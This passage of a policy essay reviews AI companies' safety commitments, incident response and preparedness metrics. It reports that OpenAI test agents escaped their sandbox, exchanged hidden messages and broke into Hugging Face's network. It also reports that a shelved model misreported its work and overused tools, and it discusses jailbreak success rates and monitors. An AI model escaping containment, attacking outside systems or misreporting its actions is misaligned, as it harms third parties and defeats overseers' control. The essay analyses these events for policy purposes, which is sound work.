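After the break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The Astra finding then had one clearly separate effect, which was that OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools from 7 August. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the model being watched.

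OpenAI also set a specific response to the most serious alarms. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better if-then commitment than the rule on releases, because it has a deadline and pausing is the default when the teams are in doubt.

### Releasing a Critical model

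On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. One version of the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. A browser and an operating system are hardly many, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its rule cautiously.

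In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that most users would get a version that refuses dangerous requests, while a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber abilities first. Other cyber defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

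The published evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is

1 − 0.915²⁰ = 0.83, or 83 per cent.

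Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and the power to ban accounts. But 91.5 per cent is not reassuring by itself, and the company did not publish a combined figure for all its defences.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result as evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 100 tests.

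### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI would move on to improving the safety of future models.

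According to Zeff, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about asking permission before acting, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The earlier version's good results in such tests did not carry over to the next one, which is a strong argument for testing each version separately.

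As far as OpenAI has disclosed, this decision did not involve a new capability threshold. Its framework requires safeguards against a Critical model acting on its own, and in September it had set "a very high standard for alignment" for models with Astra's abilities, so the decision fits its rules. But OpenAI had not published the score a model needed, and it also had commercial and political reasons to wait. Customers would not want an assistant that misreports its work. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

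In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and it meant the revision to cover training as well as release. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. The April 2025 version, which has no detailed standard for Critical models, therefore seems to be still in force.

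### Which promises held

The two companies have mostly kept their promises to add safeguards before a release, but they have been much more willing to change promises to stop work, to test on a fixed schedule, or to write the next set of rules in advance.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: test every three months | In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, because frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests |
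| Anthropic, 2023: apply ASL-3 to a model that shows early signs of surviving and copying itself | In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a prompt for further tests, because it no longer thought such abilities dangerous enough |
| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: apply stricter safeguards at the biological threshold | Kept in May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
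| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026, before it had to be used |
| OpenAI, 2025: have sufficient safeguards before releasing a Critical model | Kept for Astra, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level | Partial pause in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2025: update the framework before a model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a firm promise) | Not done when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical |

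Companies kept the promises they could carry out by themselves at an acceptable cost. Classifiers and monitors also let them sell their models, so safety and sales staff both wanted these safeguards. The sample is small and comes largely from the companies' own accounts, but it gives little reason to rely on a voluntary promise to pause when doing so would stop a company from selling its best model for a year.

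Some of the changes were improvements. A company that learns that a test is useless should replace it, and Anthropic's explanation for testing less often is sensible. But the company that has to obey a rule can also rewrite it when obeying becomes difficult. A drafter could reduce this problem by letting a company tighten a rule at once but apply a weaker one only to models whose training starts after the company has published it. Anthropic could then still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but the narrower standard would not have covered Claude Opus 4.

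## Preparing to respond when prevention fails

Developers add safeguards and promise pauses to prevent a catastrophe. If one starts anyway, somebody has to notice it, and somebody with authority has to contain it. People then have to repair the damage and decide when it is safe to resume work. Company frameworks long covered these tasks only thinly. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI did not find out for more than a week. Several governments have since begun to write or revise response plans.

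### What older fields settle in advance

In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for the energy sector. The department has standing channels to the companies that run power stations, so officials and engineers know whom to call during an outage. The 2013 list of sixteen sectors has no separate entry for AI. The closest fit for AI developers is the information technology sector, for which CISA is responsible.

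The International Health Regulations give governments 48 hours to assess reports of a serious outbreak. If the event might be an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, well before anyone decides whether to declare one. The WHO can also ask a government about press reports, and the government must send a first reply within a day. WHO staff noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the one-day deadline. Still, the WHO could ask early because it was watching public sources instead of waiting for an official notification.

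Nuclear regulators share a scale for incidents that runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. A regulator who hears that a foreign plant has had a level 2 event knows at once that it is minor. But early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7.

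### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI policy has no equivalent of these arrangements. A company's framework contains triggers for its own decisions about training and release, but a cloud provider, a hospital or a rival developer can seldom learn from it what the company will do once something has gone wrong. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself further. It is unclear how dangerous such a model would be, and the organisations responding to it would be discussing the problem for the first time.

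Mengesha's explanation is that a company pays the whole cost of keeping staff on standby or slowing a project, while everyone shares the benefit. Publishing a plan also reduces the company's flexibility, because regulators and competitors can see what it intends to do.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

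Suppose a developer plans to ask cloud providers to shut down any stolen copy of its model within an hour, while the largest provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but anyone who read both would see that the copy could run for days.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if their declared trigger occurred and they did nothing. Rivals and hostile governments will not share everything, so he would restrict access to the filed plans and start with single countries or small groups of companies. A minimal version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises.

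Mengesha concedes that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out. Exercise Cygnus, whose lessons were not fully acted on, supports this worry. Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, which he also cites, support a registry less than he suggests. The students could announce their intended contributions beforehand, but groups with an uncertain threshold still failed. Exchanging plans may therefore achieve little when keeping to them is burdensome, which makes the bonds more important than his emphasis on transparency implies. The registry is more promising for simpler problems, such as finding contradictions between two organisations' plans.

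### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents, which carry out long series of actions without step-by-step instructions, had broken into part of the company's internal network over a weekend. The company did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own.

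OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fullest account, attributes most of the intrusion into Hugging Face to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere. They got out of the test environment, left messages for one another, and eventually searched Hugging Face's systems for solutions. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

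OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their significance, and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents were communicating and online again.

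They had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected them a few days later. OpenAI's first effective alarm came on 19 July, about eight weeks after the team's observation in May. The next day, OpenAI staff connected the activity with the Hugging Face break-in.

The damage was limited. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used other people's accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

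Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial AI models, but these blocked the requests. The log was full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards, which were meant to prevent attacks, could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Few planners had foreseen this problem. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an emergency.

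OpenAI stopped the tests, encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, and paused some of its training. It later wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests, so nobody was reading when some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company has improved its monitors since July and knew what to look for when it checked them against the records.

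The public knows much less about how well people responded than about what the agents did. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Those dates exclude the observation in May and the alarm of 19 July. Mission Local reports that the groups also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. More may come out in court, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public.

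### Reporting laws

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office's deputy director for homeland security told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

The law has four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after somebody steals a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

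Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the fourth category to the break-in. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, although they may simply have used every available means of solving a task. The condition about testing was arguably met too, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. The last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the losses were small. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it met all these conditions, although reporting is meant to get such information to the government.

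| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, with the same definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
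| European Union, Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| California, November 2026 proposal | Most safety incidents | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | Proposed |

The European category for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on physical injury, so it suits an event like the Hugging Face break-in better than the American definitions do. A shorter deadline alone would not have changed much in July, because OpenAI told the public two days after its alarm, faster than the general deadlines for reporting safety incidents in California and New York require. The delay came earlier, between the first warning in May and when senior staff understood it.

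The reports California requires are also very short. According to CounselStack, a legal database, they must contain four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Officials could not tell from such a report whether the danger was over or whether other companies' systems had the same weakness.

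Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if no harm results. Companies would send a brief notice at once and a full account after the emergency, a sensible division that leaves staff free to contain the problem. A wider reporting duty would bring in many trivial reports, but the state could sort them by severity, as nuclear regulators do.

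The state does get some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries may help officials see a danger growing, but less than two months passed between the May warning and OpenAI's public statement. Since the incident, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, though its leaders had opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

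### The American practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the most detailed government advice on such incidents. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI and is intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. All ten practices are voluntary.

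Developers should give agents only the access they need, use computers that can be discarded after a single task, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should also write down how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate those responses where possible, and build a quick way to block or end an agent's activity. Staff should hold drills and agree beforehand on how to rate an incident's severity. Outsiders should have a way to report problems to the developer.

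Developers should watch for unexpected activity. They should also test their monitors to confirm they are switched on, and protect them because a capable agent might tamper with them.

When responding to an incident, staff should collect and keep evidence, and contain and shut down the unwanted activity. These aims can conflict. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the damaged service in July, they removed the messages that might have shown them how serious the problem was.

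After an incident, the developer should check and strengthen its containment before it lets agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the July outage without understanding the cause.

**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

The list closely matches the summer's failures, and a developer that had followed it would probably have caught the agents much earlier. It has two weaknesses as an emergency plan. The agencies left a common severity score for future work, so companies may rate the same incident differently. They also exclude cases in which an attacker secretly instructed the agent, but responders may not know in the first hours whether that happened. In July, Hugging Face could not tell whether criminals had sent the agents. A plan should therefore begin with steps that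 suit both cases, such as cutting off access and saving the logs, and leave classification until later.

Before the incident, President Trump had already ordered the creation of another kind of voluntary channel. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, instructed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs, starting with the most urgent. It resembles a lead agency's standing channels and would help against human attackers as well as AI.

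The order also called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The order states that its section on this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

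These provisions help officials prepare for a release but give them no new power to intervene in an emergency. The period of access also depends on a release date, so it might never have begun for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never planned to release. Developers can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but they are not required to.

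### British and Chinese planning

On 12 October, the British government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Officials will also consider how organisations should identify and report near-misses, and whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.

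The government's announcement partly fills the gap in the national risk register, which still treats AI as a chronic risk. But most of the measures are promises to study a problem, and the government has not yet decided who would lead the response or with what powers. Its plans for prevention are more developed. Two pilot projects have used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and the government plans to extend them.

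China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for any emergency: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue and limiting harm, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

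China therefore has common severity levels and a general chain of command, both of which the American practices lack. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless finds the country's measures for catastrophic risk underdeveloped, because current rules mostly concern content and ordinary computer security. It proposes that regulators require frontier safety frameworks for the first two phases. Although the paper is about emergency preparedness, it concentrates on prevention, and compares its focus to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

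Chinese officials had a small rehearsal in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete important data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, but restricting a product whose users are known is much easier than finding an agent that has escaped.

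A serious AI incident could easily spread between American and Chinese systems. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, the players did not know whom to blame for an attack. In such a case, a quick and believable denial from Beijing through the channel might keep the United States from retaliating for something China had not done. For that to work, both governments need officials who can answer at any hour and already know what they may disclose, and they can establish this only by practising.

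### Emergency shutdown powers

The Hugging Face incident also strengthened calls for a "kill switch". On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

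By late November, Lieu had joined the House Democratic leadership and wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new session, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. Democrats had just won both houses. President Trump had threatened before the election to veto Democratic bills, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

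In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch and outside audits. In September 2026, he asked a panel of experts to consider both, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The panel's recommendations came out on 18 November. The shutdown power would involve several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Newsom wanted action within 30 days, according to Saxena (2026) in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

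Governments have good reason to settle these powers in advance, as American reformers did for economic emergencies after 1933. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable model showed the risk of having no agreed standard of evidence. A shutdown law could state what evidence an official needs, how long an order lasts and which court can review it. Without such limits, an official could use the power to punish a company for political reasons.

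However, a power to shut models down would not have solved the main problem in July. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time, but it did not because the people with the authority to do so did not know what the agents were doing. A shutdown switch also works only on computers controlled by someone willing to cooperate. The research model was still running at OpenAI, so stopping it there was enough. If an agent had copied the model's weights to a stranger's computer, OpenAI's switch would not have affected the copy, and a government would have needed the help of whoever ran that computer.

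Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) deals with some of these difficulties. It proposes an external "safety brake" for high-consequence systems, which could pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity. Operators would test the brake beforehand. Governments would have escalating legal powers, from demanding information and extra monitoring to limiting access to computing power if necessary. Microsoft also separates mandatory reporting of serious incidents from protected sharing of near-misses, so that companies are less afraid to admit near-misses. It recommends national contact points and cross-border exercises.

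Powers to restrict a model by degrees are better than an off switch because hospitals and banks may depend on the same model that is causing trouble elsewhere. Officials could, for example, suspend its ability to run code while leaving it able to answer questions. The proposals would also give a major role to companies that rent out computing power, of which Microsoft is one of the largest. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, but cloud providers can see and stop activity that a model's developer cannot.

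### Speed and private control

The table compares the arrangements by four things a planner would want to know.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who may act | How fast | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules since August 2026 | Automated monitors | Staff on call | Expected to pause unless they can rule out a severe alarm within 30 minutes | The monitors, on records of the July incident |
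| US practices, October 2026 | The developer, or outsiders who report to it | The developer | "Rapidly" | Developers should hold their own drills |
| Executive Order 14409 | Companies and agencies looking for software flaws | The clearinghouse coordinates repairs | Most urgent flaws first | Not against an escaped agent |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | The developer or a member of the public | The state receives reports | 15 days, or 24 hours | The July incident did not trigger it |
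| UK measures, October 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| China's guidelines | The company offering the service | The company, with regulators above it | Depends on the case | Partly, with OpenClaw |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer or the government | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | On the department's order | Not yet law |

The deadlines look slow compared with the events they are supposed to cover. If the 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over three days, there would have been about 236 an hour. About 118 more actions would have happened while a team spent 30 minutes judging an alarm. If an official learned of the attack after 48 hours, about 11,300 actions would already have happened. Not every action does harm, and agents waste many of them, but no group of people could decide on each one in time. The first response therefore has to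 be automatic, with people deciding afterwards whether to lift the restriction. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown will sometimes stop harmless work. This is easier for a developer to accept in a test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, than in a service that a hospital uses. The same system may therefore need a quick automatic stop in the laboratory and a more gradual one outside it. Power companies face a similar choice and have long used circuit breakers that automatically cut off a damaged line to protect the rest of the grid.

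An outbreak usually moves more slowly than an AI incident, and many people who did not cause it can see it. Doctors in different hospitals report unusual cases, and laboratories in several countries can examine the same virus. A power failure is obvious to everyone it affects. With an AI system, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, including the logs, the model and the record of its reasoning, and may have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. Private control does have one advantage, because a developer can sometimes end the danger by switching off its own machines, which nobody can do to a virus.

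In July, Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not that they came from OpenAI, which did not know about the attack. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and only because of its own separate alarm. A shared contact point could have asked every large developer on 16 July whether it had been testing such agents that weekend. To answer quickly, each developer would have needed an up-to-date list of its running tests and somebody on duty who was allowed to share it.

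## Measuring whether preparation works

The people who approve a preparedness plan usually see only the document, and a plan that looks thorough can still fail. A poor plan can also seem to work if nothing ever tests it. Reviewers therefore need another way to tell whether a plan would reduce harm or merely reassure its readers. COVID-19 is the best natural test available because researchers had scored the preparedness of nearly every country a few months before the virus reached them.

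### The Global Health Security Index

*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and contain epidemics. It was a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and the Johns Hopkins centre that, under an earlier name, had run Dark Winter. The Economist Intelligence Unit collected the data.

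Its analysts answered 140 questions about each country in six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions that make an outbreak harder to handle. Some questions ask whether a country has a capacity, such as an emergency plan, and others ask whether it regularly tests that capacity in exercises or real events. The analysts used only public information. They invited all 195 governments to check the results, and 16 replied. The index therefore measures what outsiders can find out about a country's preparations, which may be more or less than the country has.

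The average score on the Global Health Security Index was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, later compared deaths in 2020 and 2021, allowing for the age of each population. Of the 57 high-income countries in their study, 40 did better than the United States.

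The index's makers defended it early in the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out that the index's profile of the United States had included serious weaknesses, with the country ranking 175th for access to health care and scoring zero for public confidence in government. The organisation argued that capacity was not enough if leaders did not make full use of it.

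This reading of the profile is fair, but it also shows a problem with the overall score. Because the score is an average, excellent laboratories can make up for a public that does not believe official advice. In Strope's example, a strong dry dock was useless once its power plant failed. The United States still ranked first in the 2021 edition, with 75.9, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the method changed, as Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) sets out.

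### Scores and deaths in the pandemic

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider et al., 2020), one of the first comparisons, found a weak correlation (r = 0.31) between a country's score on the index and its COVID-19 deaths per million by the middle of 2020. The correlation ran in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring countries tending to report more deaths.

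Timing was part of the reason. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (r = −0.55). The virus probably reached the busiest and best-connected countries first, regardless of how well they had prepared.

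Two larger studies designed to make fairer comparisons reached conflicting results. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, 2022) studied infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died, in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each outcome for conditions that governments cannot quickly change, such as income, altitude and the age of the population, then tested twelve measures of preparedness against the adjusted figures. These measures included the index, its components and a similar assessment run by the WHO.

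None of the twelve had a meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections, but not with the other outcome. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent.

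Trust is low where inequality and corruption are high, and those may be the real causes of the variation in infections. Even with trust included in the analysis, about 61 per cent of that variation remained unexplained. Still, the link between trust and infections supports Lakoff's complaint that preparedness planners have trouble seeing distrust as a cause of failure.

Ledesma and colleagues studied 183 countries and reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness. They measured excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Excess mortality had almost no correlation with the index before this adjustment (r = 0.11), but afterwards countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality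 (r = −0.39).

The association held after adjustment for national income. Each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a population-weighted average of 1.79. Two of the index's three leaders co-wrote the study, so they had an interest in the result, but they and their colleagues also reported that the association disappeared when they replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*.

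### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Results depend heavily on what researchers count, as an invented example shows. Countries A and B each have 10 million people. A is rich and well prepared, has an older population, and records every COVID-19 death. B is poorer, has a younger population, and records only one in five. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

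| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |

A did six times as badly as B by reported deaths, slightly worse by excess deaths, and about twice as well once age is taken into account. Only the measure differs between the rows. Good preparation can even make a country look worse by reported deaths, because it includes the laboratories and registries that count the dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries had more complete data.

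The last row depends on B's excess deaths, which in many poor countries are not known and have to be estimated with statistical models. For countries with low scores on the index, the estimates that Ledesma and colleagues preferred were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. If a different model put B's excess deaths at 6,000, B's ratio would fall to 0.62 and B would again look better than A. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the lower estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but the case for the index would then rest on the countries with the worst data.

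Bollyky and colleagues corrected for age and missing deaths and drew on the same institute's models, so those corrections do not explain the disagreement. A likelier reason is that they analysed infections and the fatality ratio separately, whereas deaths are the product of the two. If a well-prepared country had 15 per cent fewer infections and a fatality ratio 15 per cent lower, it would have 28 per cent fewer deaths (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). In noisy data, a study could miss both smaller differences and still detect the larger one. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, so they are closer to what a planner of vital systems wants to measure.

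Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoided most of the guesswork. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. They concluded that the index mostly reflects a country's general capacity. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, and the sample leaves out most of the poor countries where preparations might matter most. Geography also complicates the comparison. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports no meaningful relationship between scores and excess deaths among islands, which could close their borders whatever their score.

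Countries with high scores probably lost fewer people than similar countries with low scores, but much of the difference seems to have come from being well governed. Ledesma and colleagues found that the risk environment had the strongest association with mortality of the six categories, and it was the only one whose association held when they used other estimates of deaths. Emergency planning had a small association with lower mortality. Holding exercises had no clear association, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. These results don't show how many lives another exercise would save.

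### Scoring AI frameworks

Several organisations now score AI developers in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equal groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

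Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for its May 2025 policy, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Almost no company described how it would look for kinds of danger it had not already listed.

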